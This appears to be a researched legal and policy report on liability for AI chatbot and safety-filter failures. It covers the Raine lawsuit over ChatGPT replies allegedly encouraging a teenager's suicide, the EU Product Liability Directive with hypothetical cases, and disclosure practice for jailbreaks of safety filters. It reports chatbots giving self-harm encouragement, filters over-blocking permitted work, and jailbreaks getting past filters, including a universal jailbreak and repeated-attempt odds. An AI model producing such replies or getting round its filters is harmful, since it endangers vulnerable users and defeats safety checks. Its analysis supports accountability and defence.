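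Altman announced that month that OpenAI would relax some restrictions, which he said had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. That is a legitimate concern about false positives, though two months was a short time to establish that the new safeguards worked in ordinary use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, describes further changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI was therefore still working on the problem more than eight months after admitting it.

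### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product. The leading ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI.

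In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Google and the company's founders remained defendants. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law thought keeping the founders in the case was especially notable for future lawsuits.

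It is premature to call the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", as a Politico writer quoted in a George Mason University presentation (2026) does. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind courts in California.

Conway's distinction still fits the long-conversation weakness well. A safeguard's failure after many messages is a fault in how the app functions, whatever the subject of the conversation. The Raines' complaints about particular sentences are closer to objections to expression, and OpenAI can argue that Adam's death, if ChatGPT contributed to it at all, resulted from words.

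In the similar *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims proceed. The companies lost again in November 2025 when they argued that section 230 protected them, and three cases went forward to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Section 230 should help OpenAI even less, because it covers content that someone else provides and ChatGPT writes its own replies. If the San Francisco judge follows Kuhl on product liability, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims but still have a negligence case.

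### Defective design

For this claim, the Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a product with a defective design, that Adam used it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death. In California, a design is defective if either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

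OpenAI's admission helps the Raines most under the consumer expectations test. People don't expect a safety feature to weaken as they keep using a product normally, and whether OpenAI tried hard to prevent this is irrelevant under the test.

The Raines nevertheless call the long-conversation explanation "a distraction". They think the main defect was a deliberate change of rules. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care.

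This argument could support a larger award, because a deliberate choice looks worse than an unsolved technical problem. But the Raines overstate how much the rules changed. The 2022 wording did not clearly cover a person describing their own despair, and the 2025 rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Many of the replies they quote would have broken either version, which suggests that the model was not following its rules. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations may therefore be their better design claim, though it would not explain the first exchanges in which, they say, ChatGPT gave no warning.

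### Failure to warn

A manufacturer must warn of risks that it knew or could have known about, given the science of the time, if ordinary users would not recognise them. The Raines must show that OpenAI failed to warn adequately and that this failure was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

The August statement is strong evidence that the risk was real and that users could not easily see it, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew by April. The words "learned over time" imply that OpenAI had known about the weakness for a while, and it almost certainly knew before the day the Raines sued. But it gave no date, and this claim could depend on whether it knew by April or learned a few months later. The Raines need internal test results or user reports from before Adam's death.

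The plaintiffs also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. They argue that, if warned, Adam's parents would have prevented or monitored his use of ChatGPT. That is believable if the warning had been prominent when he signed up, but much less so if it had been a post on OpenAI's website, which few parents would read.

OpenAI publicly disclosed on 26 August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. If someone is harmed after that date, OpenAI can point to the disclosure, but it can no longer deny knowing about the weakness. A company post is poor notice to a teenager in distress, so the disclosure probably does more to prove OpenAI's knowledge than to shift responsibility to users.

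### Negligence

To win on negligence, the Raines must prove that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care in designing ChatGPT or warning about it, and that this failure contributed to his death. They do not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product.

To dispute the duty, OpenAI could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to professionals. The Raines can answer that those pastors were accused of failing to prevent a suicide, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam encouragement and practical help. Relying on ChatGPT's replies will make their claim easier to defend than relying on OpenAI's failure to act on the flags.

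After the admission, the dispute over reasonable care is mainly about the burden of prevention. OpenAI can argue that nobody had solved the problem and that it was working on it. That is a fair answer to the charge that it should have retrained the model sooner, but a weak one to the charge that it lacked simple interim measures, such as counting flags or repeating crisis information late in a conversation.

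In California, a claimant cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability. A jury might therefore hear about the parental controls on the design claim but have to ignore them when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. The Raines can probably use the admission that safeguards weaken for both claims because it is not itself a repair, although OpenAI may object that it was part of announcing improvements.

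The Raines also seek punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. Proof that OpenAI knew about the weakness and kept marketing ChatGPT to students would support their claim. But OpenAI's August statement also described work to fix the problem, which the company can cite as evidence that it took the danger seriously.

### Misuse, terms of use and causation

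In its November filing, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reports. It said he had broken its terms, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and that the terms warn about relying on ChatGPT's answers. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management.

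Edelson's argument is stronger. Misuse defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to people who talk about hurting themselves. The terms are also a weak defence against the family of a minor, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts and the parents are suing partly over their own loss. At most, a jury might assign some fault to Adam, which would reduce the damages without ending the case.

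OpenAI's argument about causation is more serious. Adam told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. He also said he had asked people he trusted for help, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though there are exceptions.

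To prove causation in California, the Raines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. Something is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A user's existing risk does not rule out liability, since a vulnerable person may be the one most affected by a dangerous reply. But that risk makes it harder to determine what would have happened if the safeguards had worked.

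The 100 referrals to crisis resources are less helpful to OpenAI than they first appear, because OpenAI itself has said that ChatGPT may give the right referral early in a conversation and a harmful answer later. A conversation could therefore contain a hundred good replies and still include a harmful one.

The Raines at least have logs of what Adam asked, what ChatGPT answered and when, unlike parents in Allegheny County who could not find out their scores. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the Raines quoted only selected passages, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. Experts will be able to compare the timing of particular replies with what Adam did next.

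Broad statistics are much less useful. The Raines cite Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week die by suicide after probably discussing it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT has so many users that many people will discuss suicide with it and later die, even if it harms none of them and helps some. The estimate shows how many people the safeguards need to work for, but not how many deaths their failure causes.

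### The cases in December 2026

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Five of the eight cases described in the request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Only two of the eight involved minors, so arguments about parental controls will not help most of the claimants.

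Courts have so far decided mainly procedural questions. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, in favour of a state case about Soelberg's killing of his mother (Daily Journal, 2026). The same day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That order shows that a court can impose an interim measure within days, long before it decides who is liable.

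*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and that their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. *Raine* has no reported trial date or ruling on the merits.

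Nine states are also suing OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida filed in June and the other eight on 14 October. A state that proves OpenAI misled the public may not need to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. The August 2025 statement could be especially useful to the states because they can compare it with what OpenAI told parents before and after.

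## The EU Product Liability Directive and missing updates

The Raines must persuade a Californian court that ChatGPT is a product before they can rely on strict liability. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that question by counting software and AI systems as products. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products. EU countries must implement the directive in their own laws, so people will sue under those national laws.

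The directive's most important rule for known errors concerns updates. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if it could still update the software and did not supply an update necessary for safety. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it helps victims of false negatives much more than victims of false positives.

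### Products, companies and dates

The directive applies to software however customers get it, including software that runs on the developer's servers. It covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it as part of its business, but not open-source software that people develop and share outside any business. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is only information, much as American defendants argue that it is speech. That argument would be weaker for a filter, because its function is to block content rather than inform anyone.

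Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which can be a developer or a deployer. A bank that builds a fraud filter for its own use is a manufacturer, but a bank that rents one usually is not, unless it puts its own name on the filter or substantially modifies it. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. An AI safety filter inside a chatbot is a component. If a company other than the chatbot's manufacturer supplied the filter, and a defect in the filter makes the chatbot defective, both companies are liable for the whole loss.

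The new directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither the new directive nor the old one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Products already on the market stay under the old directive from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

An older classifier can come under the new rules if it is later substantially modified. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the classifier's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it also adds a hazard or increases the risk. Retraining that only corrects a known error would not normally qualify, but retraining that introduces a serious new error might.

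### Progress in national law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

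Germany has since passed a law to implement the directive. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a vote in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for 8 October. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the Bundestag passed the law that week. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told German consumers that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

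Sweden and Austria are further behind. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's public consultation ran until 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

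The delays matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria passes its law, a person injured there by a defective filter generally has to sue under the existing Austrian statute or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

### What makes a classifier defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must ask what the public as a whole can expect, and consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. One circumstance in Article 7 fits protective classifiers closely. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must take account of any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals, the directive's explanatory preamble, give a smoke alarm as an example.

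No classifier catches everything, so this cannot mean that every miss is a defect. A court is more likely to find a defect if a classifier misses one recognisable kind of case nearly every time than if it misses a few cases of every kind. Known errors tend to follow the first pattern.

Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, they judge it by what people could expect when that control ends. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. For a filter on the developer's own servers, control lasts as long as the filter is in use, so the developer has to keep up with rising expectations. A better version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective, so Anthropic's release of an improved biology filter in August 2026 would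 not have been enough to prove a defect in the one it replaced.

Disclosure protects a manufacturer less under the directive than it does in America. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In a European case, OpenAI could not avoid liability just by pointing to its August 2025 admission about long conversations. It also could not use its terms of use to limit its liability to an injured person, because Article 15 forbids this. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

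False positives fit this definition badly. It concerns safety rather than fitness for use, and a filter that blocks too many harmless requests is usually annoying but not dangerous. But if a filter blocks a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach, and the delay makes the injury worse, the parent could reasonably say that the product was unsafe.

### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 9 helps them get the evidence. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. Courts can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its records. In Europe, TransUnion could use its complaint about searching its records by hand to argue that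 disclosure would be disproportionate, but the complaint would not be decisive.

Reed Smith warns companies that having to hand over documents is a significant change in countries where defendants have rarely had to do so, and that many EU countries do not treat in-house lawyers' messages as privileged. When an error is known, the most valuable records are likely to be test results, complaints and internal discussions about when to retrain.

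The directive also lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
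| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Mandatory safety rules can include cybersecurity requirements, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's reporting duties began in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

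The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove matters most for AI. Claimants do not have to explain how the system works or how its workings make the case hard to prove, but they must show that the defect or the causal link is "likely". The directive gives no percentage, but the recitals contrast this standard with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the excessive difficulty requirement, and Reed Smith question whether the directive allows that.

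Defendants can rebut every presumption. Even with the presumptions, a claim will fail if, judging by the numbers, the error probably made no difference, as in the example of Allegheny County's mistaken labels.

### How the two main defences fail

Suppose a company puts a phone app on sale in Croatia in January 2027. The app screens teenagers' incoming messages and hides threats. That summer, teenagers start using new slang to threaten each other. In September a children's charity tells the company that its filter misses these messages, and the company's own tests show it misses nine in ten. The company schedules retraining for summer 2028 and changes nothing in the meantime. In February 2028, classmates send a 14-year-old named Ana weeks of threats in the new slang, and the app shows her nearly all of them.

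The company might first argue that the defect arose later. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Here that is easy to prove, because nobody used the slang in January 2027. But the defence is not available if three things are true:

1. The defect is due to a lack of software updates.
2. Those updates were necessary to maintain safety.
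3. Supplying them was within the manufacturer's control.

The filter failed because it had not been trained to recognise the slang. An update could have fixed this, and the company could have sent it to every phone running the app. If the update was necessary, the company loses the defence. If teenagers had already been using the slang in January 2027, the company would have lost the defence whether or not the update was necessary, because the defect would have existed from the start.

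Article 11 also withholds the defence when a defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. Since the whole app is software, Ana's lawyers might argue that this rule applies and that they need not address whether any update was necessary. But on that reading, the separate rule on missing updates would add almost nothing for products that consist only of software. A court may prefer to apply the broader rule to defects that the manufacturer's software introduces after launch, for example through a bad update, and the narrower rule to software that stays the same while threats change.

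The company's other argument would be that the defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Unlike the "arose later" defence, this one remains available when an update is missing, but it fails if the error was already known. Here, the charity had discovered the problem five months before Ana received the threats.

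The company is unlikely to succeed in arguing that only knowledge at the launch in January 2027 counts, even though Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, and the company's reading would let it ignore everything it learned after the launch. The test is also what the best available knowledge could have revealed, not what the company actually knew, so a company does not benefit from never testing its filter.

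Countries may depart from this defence within limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

A manufacturer has a stronger defence if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it, because installation was then beyond its control. If a deployer rents or buys a filter and refuses the new version, the developer may therefore escape liability for the missing update, and the deployer is not a manufacturer unless it has modified or rebranded the filter. A person the old version fails to protect might then have to prove that the deployer was at fault under national law.

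### An injury and a lost contract

After the threats, a psychiatrist diagnoses Ana with post-traumatic stress disorder, and she needs a year of therapy. The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to the recitals, a doctor must also certify the damage, and it must affect the person's general health. Ana's diagnosis very probably qualifies, though fear or distress alone would not. She could recover the cost of therapy and, to the extent Croatian law allows, compensation for her suffering.

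Ana would also have a good chance of proving the app was defective. It was meant to prevent this kind of harm, but it missed a whole category of threats for months after the company confirmed the problem. The company could not reduce its liability by blaming her classmates, because Article 13 rules that out when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

Causation would be the main dispute. If Ana's classmates also threatened her at school, the company could argue that she would have become ill even if the app had worked. Ana could ask the court to presume a causal link because trauma is a typical result of undetected threats. The company would then have to produce evidence of what happened to her offline, which it may not have.

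In a hypothetical case, Péter, a freelance toxicologist in Budapest, pays for an AI model that went on sale in 2027. Its developer has confirmed that the safety filter wrongly blocks routine questions about pesticide residues, and expects to retrain it within three months. The filter stops Péter's analysis halfway through, so he misses a deadline and his client cancels a €40,000 contract.

The error is just as well documented as the one in Ana's case, and the loss may be easier to prove. But Péter has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, and the filter has not destroyed his data. The directive's recitals list this loss, along with privacy violations and discrimination, as damage that does not by itself create liability. Without damage that the directive covers, he cannot use its rules on evidence or its presumptions either.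 Even if the filter had corrupted his files, he could not recover for them under the directive, because it excludes data used professionally.

How a loss came about matters more than what kind of loss it is. If Ana had been an adult freelancer and her illness had cost her the same €40,000 contract, she could have claimed the money as a loss resulting from her injury. Péter would have to rely on his contract with the developer. Article 15 protects only claims under the directive, so it would not stop the developer from limiting its liability under that contract.

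The directive would exclude most of the losses in the earlier cases for the same reason, though it would cover a death like Adam Raine's. It would not cover Sergio Ramirez's embarrassment at the car dealership, the wages that Michigan seized or the benefits that Bank of America froze, unless they led to a diagnosed illness.

### Updates that fix one error and cause another

Ana's company could still argue that the missing update was not "necessary to maintain safety". It might first cite the recital on this rule, which mostly discusses cybersecurity, to claim that only security patches count. But Article 11 refers to safety in general, and recitals cannot narrow the plain words of an article. A filter that no longer catches a common kind of threat is less safe even if no hacker is involved.

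The problem is harder when retraining would create new errors. Suppose the company tests two possible updates, a fully retrained filter and a short list of the new slang terms for the existing filter to block.

| Messages per month | Current filter | Retrained filter | Current filter with slang list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats missed, new slang | 400 | 50 | 100 |
| Threats missed, other kinds | 100 | 200 | 100 |
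| Total threats missed | 500 | 250 | 200 |
| Harmless messages hidden | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

On these figures, retraining would make the app safer, even though the retrained filter would miss 100 threats a month that the old one caught. Retraining would halve the number of threats that get through, and the directive judges safety from the point of view of the public at large. The company would therefore be wrong to argue that retraining does not maintain safety because it merely exchanges one group of victims for another. The recipients of the newly missed threats might still sue, since a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

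The slang list weakens the company's position further. It is also a software update, and it would leave fewer threats undetected than retraining would, without causing the classifier to miss any it already catches. Even if the company showed that retraining was unnecessary, it would still have to explain why it had not supplied the list. Bullies would eventually find ways around the list, so it might not work for long, but it would probably have helped Ana in February.

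If no such shortcut existed and retraining caused as many misses as it prevented, the company would have a strong case that the update was not necessary. It would need test results to show this, and it would need to have tried methods that limit new errors, such as the training penalty that Ghiani and colleagues tested.

It is less clear how the directive would treat the 5,000 extra harmless messages that the retrained filter would hide each month. They matter to the people who sent them, but a hidden message seldom injures anyone, so it is doubtful that a court would count them when deciding what safety requires. The manufacturer faces the same imbalance when it sets its threshold. Under the directive, it may have to pay for a missed threat that makes someone ill, but it will almost never have to pay for hiding a harmless message. Developers can therefore reduce their liability by flagging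 more messages, though this will hurt people like Péter.

The directive sets no fixed period for preparing an update. Because liability is strict, a company could work as fast as possible and still be liable for injuries that occur before the update is ready. Courts could soften this through the definition of a defect, because people do not expect a filter to recognise slang within a week of its appearance. A delay of five months would probably be harder to excuse. The directive also does not state who must prove that an update was necessary, and no court has yet had to decide.

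According to its recitals, however, the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. A court cannot use it to order retraining. It can only make the manufacturer compensate people injured by the old version, and a manufacturer may decide that this is cheaper than retraining. A company that fails to hire human reviewers has not withheld a software update, so its failure matters only as part of the broader question of whether the product was as safe as people could expect.

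### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI companies and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the damage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

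In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025) and said it would consider whether to propose something else. The February announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

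Claims based on fault therefore generally depend on each country's own law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes, and these laws can differ greatly. Suppose a bank rents a fraud filter that wrongly blocks a shopkeeper's payment, so a supplier cancels an order. The shopkeeper has no contract with the filter's developer. Under French law, the shopkeeper can recover a purely financial loss if the developer's fault caused it directly. German law generally doesn't allow this unless the developer broke a law meant to protect people in the shopkeeper's position or caused the loss deliberately and immorally.

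The withdrawn directive would not have removed that difference, because it dealt with proof, not which losses people can recover. It would have helped most in countries where the shopkeeper already had a claim but could not get the developer's records or show what the filter had done. A complaint or test result may make it comparatively easy to prove fault for a known error. Proving that the error caused a particular payment to be blocked is harder, and a presumption of causation would have helped with that.

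On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under that law can punish a company without compensating its victims.

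Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's argument is reasonable for someone like Ana, who can use the Product Liability Directive. It is much weaker for the shopkeeper, because the directive does not cover the shopkeeper's loss and the AI Act gives no general right to compensation.

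## How flaws in AI safety filters are reported and repaired

Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer may have to pay for injuries that an update it failed to provide would have prevented. But a developer can only correct errors it knows about, and outsiders discover many of the flaws in AI safety filters. The software industry has long-standing customs for how outsiders report security flaws and how long they wait before making them public. AI companies have adopted some of these customs for jailbreaks, but have done much less for people whose harmless requests a filter blocks.

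### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

A researcher who finds a security flaw can publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers. Telling only the company avoids that risk, but the company may then do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise with five steps:

1. The researcher privately tells the company what the flaw is and how to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
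3. Both sides keep the details secret for a limited time, known as an embargo.
4. The company releases a fix.
5. The researcher or the company publishes the details, so that users know to install the fix and other developers can look for the same mistake.

When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify them all. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began this work in 1988. It normally publishes the flaw 45 days after first contacting a company, even if there is no fix.

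Fixed deadlines seem to have made companies repair flaws faster. Since 2014 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally given companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Companies fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Some of that improvement may have had other causes, since companies were getting better at releasing updates anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) made a more direct comparison and found that, at any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public.

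### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has turned parts of this custom into law. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which broadly means software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers' duties begin on two dates:

| Start date | What the manufacturer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Warn the authorities about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours after learning of it |
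| 11 September 2026 | Send a fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it |
| 11 September 2026 | Send a final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| 11 December 2027 | Repair vulnerabilities, generally with free security updates | "Without delay", for a support period that is normally at least five years |
| 11 December 2027 | Have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports | Throughout the support period |
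| 11 December 2027 | Publish information about repaired vulnerabilities | Once an update is available |

The reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The repair duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether an AI safety filter falls under the Act depends partly on how people get it. A filter that customers download is a product. So is a chatbot's phone app, and the Act also covers the developer's own servers if the app can't work without them. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act.

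The kind of error matters too, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets a stranger use someone's AI assistant to read their email clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological information from a model is a doubtful case because the attacker hasn't broken into anyone else's account or computer, but the definition of a cyber threat is broad enough for a regulator to argue that it applies. Even then, a report from a well-meaning researcher would not trigger the 24-hour deadline, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw.

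Blocking harmless questions is not a vulnerability in this sense. The Act therefore does not help someone like Péter, the toxicologist who lost a contract because a filter blocked his analysis.

### Why a filter is harder to patch

Retraining a filter only changes how often it makes a mistake, whereas a programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often show that the flaw is gone. After Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026, the reported technique for getting past it still occasionally worked.

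A small failure rate matters more if attackers can keep trying. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The developer can make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts after repeated flags.

Repairing a filter may also harm other users by blocking more of their harmless requests. Suppose a filter handles 10 million harmless coding requests a day, and a repair raises the share it blocks from 1% to 1.5%. The filter would then block another 50,000 of them every day. Security patches for ordinary software sometimes break things too, but they rarely leave users with a permanent rise in errors.

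The other difficulty is that a filter may learn to stop the reported technique but miss variants of it. CNAS explains that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and that better training data can make this boundary more accurate but never perfect. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

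Vassilev's proof shows that a way through always exists, but it doesn't show that attackers can find it easily. The evidence on how hard this is is mixed. CNAS reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. But in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

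Ordinary software also has variants of known flaws. Project Zero found that six of the 24 previously unknown flaws it saw attackers exploit in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Filters therefore differ from ordinary software only in degree, and the difference doesn't excuse a developer from repairing what it can. But because of this difference, a developer should not call a filter "fixed" without saying how many attempts the new version stops, whether staff tested variants, and how many more harmless requests it blocks.

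A filter is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because a developer that runs its own filter can update it for every user at once, while software owners may take months to install a patch. This weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret long after the repair, unless the technique that exploited it still works on other companies' models.

### Google's view and a reply

Google's bug bounty programme pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting security flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report unsafe content through each product's feedback tools instead. These tools record details, such as the model version, that staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term,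 model-wide safety training".

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute that such repairs must be slow. Both have found jailbreaks in leading models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe the jailbreak that produced it. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warns that it may take no action.

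Google is probably right about the model, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right about the filter around it. Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity filter in less than three weeks, while OpenAI was still working on ChatGPT's behaviour in long conversations more than eight months after admitting the weakness. Google is also right that reports need technical details, but developers could request these in a form for researchers. Even if a repair will take a year, the developer needs the report right away so that it can choose an interim measure.

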